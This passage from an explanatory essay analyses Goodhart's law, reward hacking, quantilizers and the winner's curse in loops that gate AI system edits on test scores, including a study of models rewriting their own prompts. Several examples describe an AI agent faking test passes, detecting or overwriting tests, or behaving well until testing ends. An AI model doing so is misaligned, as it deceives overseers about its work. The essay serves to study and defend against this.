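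J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and true reward functions are unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy value can never lower the true value. Two policies may still tie under one function and differ under the other.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen loses at most 1 and any gain in the proxy is worth at least 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Skalse and colleagues conclude that it is safe, roughly, to omit details that together matter less than any single thing the proxy includes. This is a strict condition for a gate that averages 100 equally important tests. One extra pass is enough for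 acceptance, so everything outside the tests would together have to matter no more than one of them.

Even the safe proxy fails if the robot can choose its actions at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, has a proxy value of 0.6 and a true value of 0.6. One that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result about such failures. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. On any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a region where every policy can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the region, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The set of all stochastic policies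 contains such a region, so a proxy is safe on that set only if it is equivalent to the true reward or one of the two is trivial.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts, which record how often it is expected to take each action in each state. An open set of policies corresponds to an open region in the space of visit counts, and each reward function has a direction in which value increases fastest. Unless the proxy and the true reward share that direction, some small step within the region raises one value and lowers the other. A high pass mark alone does not make a proxy unhackable, because the policies that come close to the best proxy score still include an open set.

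For any true reward and any finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent. They gradually rotate the true reward towards one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. A pair must tie before it reverses, and a reward function at that point has the required properties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

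This guarantee is of limited help to a gate that compares a few candidates. It never covers a single comparison between an incumbent and a candidate, because two points always lie on a line. If the two versions differ in true value, the proxy can only rank them correctly, tie them or reverse them. With more candidates, the theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but the gate may not be using it. To check the gate's proxy, the owner would need to know the candidates' true order, which would make the proxy unnecessary. A small set leaves fewer pairs that could be reversed, but a loop that runs for many rounds draws from a very large space of possible edits, and the owner has to choose the metrics before seeing those edits.

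*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to two policies, an optimised one and a reference. This matches the gate's decision more closely than a theorem about all policies, because the proxy only has to rank the pair being compared correctly.

A gate that tests candidates in a simulation can accept a harmful change even when its reward function is correct. A world model predicts how an environment responds to actions, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines one as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and that the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward on a finite set do not guarantee a safe world model. For example, a shop could score its refund agent by the right standard and still accept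 a worse version because its simulated customers don't behave like real ones.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". One reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the search is to find it. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who wrote faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

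### What happens as the pass mark rises

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, ask what happens on average rather than whether a reversal exists. They write the measured score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between score and goal. They model optimisation as keeping only cases with M > m and letting m rise. At any given m, this selection works like a gate with a fixed pass mark, and the cases correspond to candidates that a generator draws at random. The paper distinguishes four outcomes.

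| Goodhart effect | Average goal among accepted cases as m rises | Correlation of score and goal among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Approaches its minimum | Not part of the definition |

The distinction between weak and strong Goodhart effects comes from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). The effect is weak when over-optimising a metric is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. The paper proves that the effect depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, that is, on how common extreme errors are. Very large values are extremely rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and much more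 common in a heavy-tailed one. If goal and discrepancy are independent and both have light tails, the effect is benign. If only the discrepancy has a heavy tail, the effect is weak, because a very high score is then more likely to come from a large error than from a good system.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. Suppose goal and discrepancy are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. When a is greater than b, the average goal among accepted cases is approximately

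m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

for large m. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point on the pass mark adds about 0.8 points to the average goal. The correlation between score and goal still falls to zero, because nearly all the accepted scores lie just above the mark and the small differences between them carry little information. The score can no longer rank the accepted candidates, but the gate still does its job.

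The condition that a exceeds b matters because the formula, which follows from ordinary regression, also holds when the discrepancy varies more than the goal, and the factor can then be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so a higher pass mark lowers the average goal. This can happen without a heavy tail if candidates raise their scores mostly in ways that reduce the goal, as when an agent shifts its time from tidying to fixing bugs.

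In the other case, the goal is exponentially distributed, so it cannot fall below zero, and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. The average goal among accepted cases then shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now stands for the shape of the tail and a larger b means a lighter tail. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, the reverse of the pattern under independence, because a very large discrepancy is then a surer sign of a very small goal. Predicting the effect therefore requires knowing how the discrepancy relates to the goal as well as how large it can get.

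These results describe a limit as m grows, while most gates use scores with a maximum. A bounded score can behave similarly. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is worthless but detects the tests and scores 100 points, while every other candidate's score reflects its quality. If a tenth of the other candidates reach a pass mark of 80, about 1% of the accepted candidates are worthless. If the pass mark is 99 and only one in 10,000 of the others reaches it, about 91% of the accepted candidates are worthless.

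### Where real loops depart from the assumptions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes a robot that raises the proxy to its highest attainable value, but most loops stop after a fixed number of test runs. In the recommender example, a loop that stopped before revenue and engagement reached 7 would have left the system better than it began. Skalse and colleagues also name limits on optimisation as one way to prevent reward hacking. How much search is safe depends on the starting point. A badly neglected system has room to improve before the trade-offs make it worse, but the first accepted change can harm a system that is already well balanced.

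Properties can also improve together. In the teaching example, the same bonus that lowered the benefit when the tasks were substitutes raised it when they were complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares such links between an employee's tasks to interactions between the dimensions of an AI system's output. If a coding agent's later tasks build on its own earlier code, writing clear code may help it fix more bugs, and selection on bugs fixed would then favour readability. But clear code may also take longer to write, so readability could be a complement to one metric and a substitute for another, and each pair of properties has to be checked separately.

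Finally, the theorems about trade-offs assume that resources are scarce. Suppose the recommender starts with 1 for revenue and engagement and 5 for diversity and well-being, which uses 52 of the 100 units. Revenue and engagement can then rise to 5 each without lowering the other two, and utility goes from 12 to 20. A better underlying model or a longer time limit creates slack by making more combinations attainable, but the gate does not reserve that slack for the unmeasured properties. As long as an agent finishes in six of its ten minutes, a candidate can spend more time on bugs without spending less on tidying. Once the agent uses all ten, any extra time for bugs has to come from other work.

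## Which forms of Goodhart's law apply to a fixed pass mark?

The theorems about trade-offs concern systems that maximise a score. A gate with a fixed pass mark doesn't require this, because it accepts a candidate that just reaches the mark as readily as one that far exceeds it. How much protection this gives depends on why the score and the goal diverge. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways they can diverge, building on a list Garrabrant published in 2017. They define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation.

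### The four variants

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. In the simplest model, a candidate's score equals its true value plus normally distributed noise. A candidate with a high score probably has a high true value, but it probably also has a favourable error, so on average its true value is lower than its score. Suppose the true success rates of proposed refund agents average 70% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the gate's scores add an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points. An agent that scores 83 then has an expected true rate of 70 + 13 × 36/52 = 79%. It clears a pass mark of 80, although its true rate is more likely than not below 80. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact metric can avoid this effect. Selection still helps, because agents that pass are better on average than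 those that fail.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves the system into a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts this with the regressional variant by treating height as a proxy for basketball skill. In the regressional case, height helps, but a random person who is 7 feet tall would probably be worse than the best player, who is only 6 feet 3 inches. The extremal example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. He was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk, so the relationship between height and skill no longer held at his height.

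Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal variant into two cases. In one, the proxy rests on a model that is too simple. Suppose customers' satisfaction with a support agent's answers is 4L − L², where L is the length in hundreds of words. Past answers ran from 50 to 150 words, and over that range satisfaction rises almost linearly from 1.75 to 3.75. A company that uses length as its metric and sets the mark at 150 words gets good answers. At 400 words, satisfaction is zero, although a straight line through the old endpoints predicts 8.75.

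In the other case, the relationship between score and quality changes at some boundary. Suppose 5 of the 100 tests in a selection set have wrong reference answers. A system that answers everything correctly scores 95, so a candidate that scores 98 must have given at least three wrong answers. Better work alone can raise a score as far as 95, but any score above that requires errors.

Causal Goodhart requires someone to act on the score or its causes, whereas the regressional and extremal variants need only selection. A gate by itself only selects. If the candidates existed before anyone chose the tests, accepting one of them can't change how its score relates to its quality. The generator, however, edits the system in order to raise the score, and that is an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds:

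- The intervention can set a shared cause of the score and the goal. If every candidate gets the maximum time per task, both the score and the work may improve, but the remaining differences between scores carry less information about quality.
- It can set an intermediate step between the goal and the score. Suppose an agent that understands the refund policy tends to cite the right clause, and the gate gives points for citations. An edit that tells the agent always to cite a clause raises the score without improving its understanding.
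- It can set the score directly, as when a teacher changes the grades or a candidate overwrites the test results.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goal. In one form, that party selects versions before the gate does. Suppose a vendor of refund agents wants them to recommend its paid services. It tests many versions privately and submits only those that recommend the services and happen to score above their real quality. When the gate picks the high scorers, it also picks the recommendations. In the other form, the owner creates the problem by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Similarly, paying a contractor for each accepted bug fix gives the contractor a reason to plant bugs.

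A random generator has no goal, so it can't be an adversary. An AI generator is one if it pursues something other than the owner's goal, but that is hard to detect by testing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that adversaries have a reason to delay manipulation until the tests are over. Such a candidate would pass the acceptance test on its merits and cause harm only later.

### Is this still Goodhart's law?

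*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional variant should not count as a form of Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height is an imperfect measure of ability, but selecting on it makes it no worse. Strathern's wording requires a measure to stop being good, and Goodhart's requires a regularity to collapse, but neither happens here. People simply can't optimise perfectly what they can't measure perfectly. The post suggests reserving the term for failures beyond this unavoidable error. It also considers "adversarial" too broad a category because it covers, among other things, badly placed incentives and agents that corrupt the information their employer receives.

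Manheim agreed in the comments that adversarial Goodhart was less clear than the other variants and said that the joint paper had acknowledged this. In later work on cases with several agents, he concluded that they all reduce to single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. He also denied that they are all conflicts between an employer and an agent, because some are tragedies of the commons. On the regressional variant, he mainly referred to the paper's clearer account of why the extremes of two correlated quantities do not coincide.

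The objection that the regressional variant should not be called Goodhart's law seems right. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires the relationship between score and goal to collapse, but in their simple model each extra point of score still predicts the same gain in the goal. Only the correlation among the accepted candidates weakens, which is the effect that Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign. The distinction matters when setting the pass mark, because a higher mark yields better candidates if noise is the only problem but can yield worse ones under any of the other three variants.

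### What a fixed mark changes

A fixed mark limits extremal effects because it never requires an extreme score. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 candidates was worthless but scored 100 by detecting the tests. These candidates made up about 1% of those that reached a mark of 80. If a loop instead tries 1,000 candidates and keeps the highest scorer, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of accepting a worthless one, assuming no other candidate reaches 100.

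*Embedded Agency* gives a rough order in which the forms of Goodhart's law appear as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and then adversarial. A pass mark that ordinary candidates can reach keeps the optimisation weak, so it should mostly limit a loop to the earlier forms. But a generator that can edit the test files can cause problems without a long search.

A fixed mark also rewards the quickest way of reaching it. Suppose a coding agent passes 80 tests out of 100 and the mark is 90. Repairing a bug takes six minutes, while writing code that recognises one test and returns the expected answer takes one. If the agent chooses the quickest edits and stops at the mark, it will fake ten passes in ten minutes instead of spending an hour on repairs. Its score rises to 90, but users get the same quality as before.

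Maximising the score would not necessarily be worse than stopping at the pass mark. If the generator can fake all 20 missing passes, it will fake 20 instead of ten, and users again gain nothing. But if it can fake only ten, it has to repair the other ten bugs to get a full score, and users end up with a better system than under the fixed mark. Whether stopping early helps therefore depends on whether the generator runs out of real repairs or faked passes first.

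### Satisficing and quantilizers

Satisficing means choosing an option that meets some minimum standard instead of looking for the best one. One objection to building AI systems this way is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to meet a minimum standard. A change to a system can pass an acceptance test in a similar way. For example, an edit that tells a coding agent to keep trying variations until every visible test passes may clear a modest pass mark, but it adds a score maximiser to the accepted system.

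Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a more exact rule in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarised. A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution γ over possible actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by γ. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. If handing the decision to a maximiser is very unlikely under γ, the quantilizer will seldom do it, even when that action has a high expected utility.

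A gate with a fixed mark works as a quantilizer if the generator draws candidates independently from an unchanging distribution γ and the loop keeps the first one that reaches the mark. The accepted candidate is then a random draw from those that would pass. If a tenth of all candidates would pass, the loop is a 0.1-quantilizer that ranks by score.

The random choice limits unmeasured harm. Let h(x) ≥ 0 be the harm that candidate x does, and let q be the share of candidates that pass. No candidate is more than 1/q times as likely to come out of the gate as to come out of the generator, so

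E[h(x) | x passes] ≤ E[h(x)] / q.

If a tenth of the generator's proposals pass (q = 0.1), accepted candidates do at most ten times as much harm on average as its ordinary proposals. Taylor proves this bound for quantilizers, and also that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit average harm in this way. With a fixed pass mark, the factor stays at 1/q however many candidates the gate rejects first, but for a loop that keeps the best of n candidates it is n, which grows as the search continues.

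*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows how to choose the mark in a related problem. An agent visits N states, each of which displays a reward between 0 and 1, but up to k of the displays are false. The agent then picks a state at random from those that display at least δ and stays there. A low δ admits mediocre states, while a high δ leaves few honest states among which a false one could go unchosen. If enough states really are good, the best compromise is

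δ = 1 − √(k/N),

and the agent's average loss, compared with always being in the best state, is at most 1 − (1 − √(k/N))². If one state in 1,000 is false, δ is about 0.97 and the loss is at most about 0.06. In the worst case, an agent that always goes to the highest displayed reward loses almost everything.

Random choice helps less when many candidates use the same flaw. In the reinforcement learning problem, many policies may collect their reward from the same false state, so a random choice among high-scoring policies would probably still lead there. An AI generator could likewise propose the same trick for passing the tests in hundreds of wordings. If nine in ten passing candidates use the trick, a random choice among them has a 90% chance of accepting it. The paper proposes sampling from policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states, but describes this method as theoretical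 and unsuitable for practical use.

As MIRI notes, a quantilizer also depends heavily on the choice of γ. For a gate, γ is the distribution of changes the generator proposes. A language model told to make the tests pass may often propose harmful shortcuts, and a bound of ten times a large average harm guarantees little. A generator that learns from rejected candidates also changes γ, so the bound would have to use its latest proposals.

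### How a series of marks becomes maximisation

A pass mark loses the advantage of being fixed when each accepted candidate's score becomes the mark for the next. The greedy rule does this automatically, so although each decision looks like satisficing, the mark rises with every acceptance and never falls. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a similar process in a footnote about evolution, in which the states selected in one generation determine which states are likely in the next.

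The greedy rule, which replaces the incumbent whenever a candidate beats every earlier version, can give exactly the same result as maximisation. Suppose the generator draws each candidate independently from the same distribution, with no ties and no noise in the scoring. After 999 proposals, the incumbent is the best of 1,000 draws, counting the original. The log of accepted changes would give little sign of such intense selection, because the expected number of replacements is only 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 6.5.

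Each replacement also makes the next pass less likely. If the incumbent is a single random draw, on average half of all candidates would beat it. Each replacement halves that average, so after nine replacements only about one candidate in 1,000 would pass, on average. A loop that started with an easy pass mark then has a severe one, although nobody decided to raise it.

Real generators usually edit the incumbent instead of drawing a new version from scratch. If there are finitely many possible versions and every round has at least a fixed chance p > 0 of proposing one with the highest possible score, the loop still eventually reaches that score. The probability that it has not done so after t rounds is at most (1 − p)ᵗ, which tends to zero. If the generator can make only small edits, the loop may instead stop at a local maximum below the highest possible score, where no available edit raises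 the score.

In the example with five wrong reference answers, a system that answers everything correctly scores 95. Under a fixed mark of 90, it passes and the loop can stop there. Under the greedy rule, it becomes the incumbent. Selection favoured correct answers up to that point, but any replacement must now score at least 96, so it must give at least one wrong answer.

The limit on harm also weakens when a loop makes several choices in a row. If it makes three, each from the top tenth, a particular combination of edits can become up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the generator alone. This matters if the edits are harmful only together, for example because they remove three protections that could each have prevented the same accident. If each edit does its harm separately, the factor of ten applies to each edit's share of the total. Taylor likewise found that ordinary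 quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Requiring a minimum gain over the incumbent slows the rise in the pass mark but doesn't reverse it. If the minimum is two points on a 100-point scale, a loop that starts at 80 can make at most ten replacements, each of which raises the score. A fixed mark avoids this rise, but the system's unmeasured properties can still drift if the loop keeps replacing incumbents. If accepted edits lower readability by 0.01 on average, readability falls by about 0.20 over 20 replacements, even if the score never changes. The safeguard is therefore to keep the mark fixed and stop once a candidate passes.

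### Do results gather at the mark?

If people or programs aim for a threshold, their results should cluster on its favourable side. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* gives the example of a tax of 10% on incomes up to some limit and 15% on the whole of any higher income. With a limit of $50,000, someone who earns exactly that keeps $45,000, while someone who earns a dollar more keeps about $42,501 and would have to earn about $52,941 to keep $45,000. Incomes just above the limit should therefore be rare. Studies of schools, hospitals and academic journals have looked for similar distortions, but a distortion near the threshold doesn't by itself show that anything unmeasured got worse.

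Schools in the United States came under pressure to raise the number of pupils who scored "proficient". A pupil who moves from far below the line to just below it adds nothing to that number. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago's public schools after a district reform in 1996 and after the federal No Child Left Behind law took effect in 2002. They compared pupils with earlier pupils who had similar past scores but took the same tests before the results had such consequences for schools. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the lowest achievers. The required standard varied between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near whichever line applied.

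This is evidence about where teachers directed their effort, not about whether scores bunched just above the pass mark. It also shows that the gains left out pupils who had little effect on the pass count. It doesn't establish that those pupils learned less than they would have without the reforms, and because the outcome was a test score, it can't show effects outside the tests. An acceptance test that scores each task as pass or fail creates the same incentive to neglect very hard tasks, since half-solving one earns no credit.

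Waiting times in English emergency departments cluster more clearly at the threshold, but the target also benefited patients. Since the mid-2000s, hospitals have had a target to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) found a sharp spike in departures just before the four-hour point. They compared actual waiting times with an estimate of what they would have been without the target, and found that it shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. It also distorted decisions, as doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, which raised costs. But deaths among affected patients, which the target did not measure, fell by 14%, and further comparisons suggested that this was due to the shorter waits and not the extra admissions.

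In academic research, a result usually counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Brodeur, Lé, Sangnier and Zylberberg (2016), in *Star Wars*, collected about 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. A preference among journals for smaller p-values could not fully explain this pattern. They estimated that the excess made up 10 to 20% of the results that were only just significant, and concluded that some researchers had chosen the version of their analysis that gave a p-value below 0.05. The study did not test whether the results in the excess were false.

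*Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2020) examined over 21,000 tests from 25 economics journals and found that the problem varied greatly by research method. It was worse for instrumental variables than for randomised trials. The instrumental variables technique gives researchers considerable freedom in choosing what to analyse. An AI generator that can run the acceptance tests privately has the same kind of freedom, since it can try many versions and submit only one that passes.

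A cluster of accepted candidates just above a gate's mark is weak evidence that the generator is targeting the mark. If high scores are rare, most candidates that pass will only just pass, even when the generator has no information about the mark. A shortage of candidates just below the mark is stronger evidence, as with the missing p-values in economics. To check for a shortage, the owner has to keep the scores of rejected candidates, including any that the generator tested but never submitted.

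## How much of an accepted gain is only measurement noise?

A generator that tests many versions privately and submits the best one will tend to submit one that scored well partly by luck. The same thing happens in a gate that scores several candidates and keeps the highest. Suppose four candidates all have a true success rate of 70%, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the four scores averages about 75%, because the gate picks whichever candidate had the most favourable error. With 16 such candidates, the highest averages about 79%.

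This bias is called the winner's curse. In *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026), AI agents trained a program to play the card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. The best of many saved versions gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the random seeds that the agents had used to choose it, but lost 0.7 points on new seeds. The project then added a gate that re-checks each candidate on seeds not used to select it.

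### The size of the overstatement

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for the bias. In their model, a generator proposes K candidates per round, and the gate scores them on the same n items as the incumbent. The candidates' true gains over the incumbent are normally distributed with standard deviation s. Each measured gain also contains two errors. One is the same for every candidate, because they all face the same incumbent on the same items, so it doesn't affect which candidate comes first. It averages zero on a fresh set, meaning one that no earlier decision has used. The other error is independent for each candidate and has standard deviation e. On a fresh set, the measured gain of the best-scoring candidate exceeds its true gain by an average of

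(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

- σ = √(s² + e²) is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a round.
- h² = s²/σ² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates.
- κ is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

If four candidates have a true spread of 2 points and an independent error of 5 points, then σ = √29 ≈ 5.39 and h² = 4/29 ≈ 0.14, so the overstatement is 0.86 × 5.39 × 1.03, or about 4.8 points. The winner appears about 5.5 points better than the average of the four but is really 0.8 points better.

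An error of 5 points is realistic for a small selection set. In the model, e² is half the variance of the item-by-item difference between two candidates, divided by the number of items, n. If two equally good candidates differ in correctness on 8% of items and the gate uses 16 items, e is √(0.04/16) = 0.05, or 5 points. With 256 items, e falls to 1.25 points and the overstatement falls to about 0.7 points.

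The formula describes the best-scoring candidate before the gate decides whether to accept it. The bias can be larger among accepted candidates, because a bad candidate can pass only if the error is in its favour. Suppose a single candidate is truly 5 points worse than the incumbent and the error in its measured gain has a standard deviation of 5 points. The greedy rule accepts it about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages +2.6 points, which overstates the true change by 7.6 points.

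### A decline made of reported gains

A loop can make a system steadily worse even though every accepted step shows a measured gain. Suppose every candidate is truly 2 points worse than the incumbent, each round has four candidates and a fresh selection set, and the only error is the independent error of 5 points. The greedy rule accepts a candidate whenever at least one of the four scores is more than 2 points too high, which happens in about 82% of rounds. The average accepted step shows a gain of about 4.2 points but makes the system 2 points worse. After ten rounds, the measured gains add up to about 35 points on average, while the system is about 16 points worse.

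Testing more candidates per round makes this worse, because the largest chance gain among them tends to be larger. With one candidate, the loop would accept a change in 34% of rounds. More selection items help, and with 16 times as many, a loop with four candidates would accept a change in about 20% of rounds.

A gate can guard against harmful proposals by requiring a larger measured gain. Hu and Tang show that if proposals change the true score by μ on average and all errors are independent, the threshold with the best expected result for a single round is −μe²/s². With μ = −2, s = 2 and e = 5, the gate should require a candidate to score at least 12.5 points above the incumbent. The greedy rule's threshold of zero is best only if proposals have no effect on average.

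### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested these ideas on loops in which language models rewrite their own instructions. Most runs used the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In each round, the model was given its current instruction, a description of the task and four items it had got wrong, and it wrote four new versions of the instruction. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." Hu and Tang held out 600 items for each task.

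The exploratory runs also scored every candidate on the reserved items. The first rewrite usually helped on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and rewrites lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points on average. With 16 selection items, the winner's real advantage over the average candidate in its round was only 1 to 51% of its measured advantage.

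For the main study, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses and a plan before the first run, although they finished the analysis script ten minutes into the runs, when 16 of 336 had finished. They used four combinations of model and task, with nine arms and eight repetitions per arm. Three arms used the greedy rule with 16, 64 or 256 selection items. The other six tried three stricter rules with 16 and 64 items:

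- McNemar's test, a standard test on wins and losses, accepts the best candidate only if its lead is statistically significant.
- A Bayes gate uses an earlier pilot run to estimate how good proposals usually are, and accepts a candidate only if both its expected true gain and its measured gain are positive.
- Select-then-confirm chooses a candidate on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.

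The model's failure examples came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

When the greedy loops used 16 items to select changes, their final scores exceeded their held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The other hypotheses did less well.

| Hypothesis | Result (points, ± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Final scores are closer to held-out accuracy with 256 items than with 16 | Gap fell by 14.7 to 15.9 in three settings, and by 10.5 ± 4.6 on Banking77 (p = 0.058) |
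| Greedy loops gain more held-out accuracy with 256 items than with 16 | +10.5 ± 2.6 and +6.4 ± 0.7 on TREC, but only +1.6 ± 2.2 on GSM8K |
| Greedy loops with 16 items make Banking77 worse | −0.6 ± 0.7, no clear loss |
| The Bayes gate beats the greedy rule with 16 items | −2.1 ± 1.1, no improvement |
| Select-then-confirm beats the greedy rule with 16 items | −1.6 ± 1.2, no improvement |

On Banking77, the 16-item greedy loops raised their own scores by 12.5 points without improving held-out accuracy, so the whole reported gain was noise. On TREC, the 16-item loops did improve, by about 14 points. A loop can therefore be useful even when its score is badly inflated, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether it is useful.

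McNemar's test avoided most of the inflation by accepting very few changes. With 16 items on TREC, it ended 7.4 points below the greedy rule for the smaller model and 12.3 points below it for the larger one.

### Stronger starting points and other optimisers

A one-sentence instruction leaves a lot of room for real improvement. Hu and Tang therefore also started loops from a competent instruction, using the newer Qwen3.5-4B, and ran two published optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA returns the candidate with the highest validation average. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions and uses Bayesian optimisation to search it for the one with the best validation score. The table compares the gain on the selection or validation set with the gain on the 600 held-out items.

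| Method and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy loop, competent start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Greedy loop, competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
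| GEPA, strong start, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, about half of GEPA's reported gain on TREC was real, but hardly any of its gain on Banking77 was. These figures don't contradict the gains that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, which came from separate test sets. The samples are also small, with eight repetitions for the loops and five for the optimisers. Hu and Tang added four of the loop repetitions after seeing the first results.

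A larger validation set made GEPA's reports more accurate without making its programs better. Scoring each candidate on a larger set takes more test runs, so GEPA can try fewer candidates within a fixed number of runs. When Hu and Tang ran GEPA from the one-sentence start to 2,250 test runs, its pool held 91 programs with a 16-item validation set and only nine with a 256-item set, but the held-out gains were about the same. For MIPROv2, the larger set doubled the held-out gain on TREC, and the pool of instructions was nearly the same with either set.

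### Reusing the same selection set

The formula assumes a fresh selection set, but most loops use the same items in every round, so an incumbent that did well by luck keeps its lucky score. Hu and Tang call the difference between a program's selection-set score and its held-out accuracy its inflation. An accepted step overstates the gain by exactly the change in the incumbent's inflation, so the overstatements add up to the total increase in inflation since the loop started.

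In the main study's greedy loops with 16 items, the incumbent's inflation exceeded the starting instruction's by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. With 256 items, the difference was 1.7 points at the end.

An inflated incumbent score can also make the gate stricter. Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 70% scores 80% on the selection set by luck. A candidate with a true accuracy of 74% and no luck scores 74%, and the greedy rule rejects it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in, because the loop could get stuck with a version that it chose partly by luck. The effect is weaker if candidates keep some of the incumbent's lucky points. For example, if the better candidate is a light rewrite that keeps 8 of the 10 points, it scores 82% and passes.

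The evidence is consistent with lock-in but does not isolate its effect. In the first round, before any selection, accepted steps with 16 items overstated the gain by 9.1 points on average, compared with 9.0 in the model, although the model was off by several points in individual settings. Later steps overstated it by only 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 for a fresh set, as expected if the incumbent's inflated score counted against its challengers. It is less clear whether lock-in causes loops to miss real improvements. In exploratory runs, 14% of late candidates appeared better than the incumbent by up to 1.8 points, but that is within one standard error of zero, so they may not have been better.

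Drawing new items every round would remove the incumbent's old luck from the comparison. Hu and Tang tried this with three repetitions in one setting, TREC with 64 items. The loops with new items accepted 33 changes instead of 16 and ended with a smaller held-out gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. If most proposals are harmful, each new draw gives another bad candidate a chance to pass by luck, while an incumbent that keeps its inflated score is harder to replace. Three repetitions are too few to establish this, and the loops with new items also had fewer valid candidates per round.

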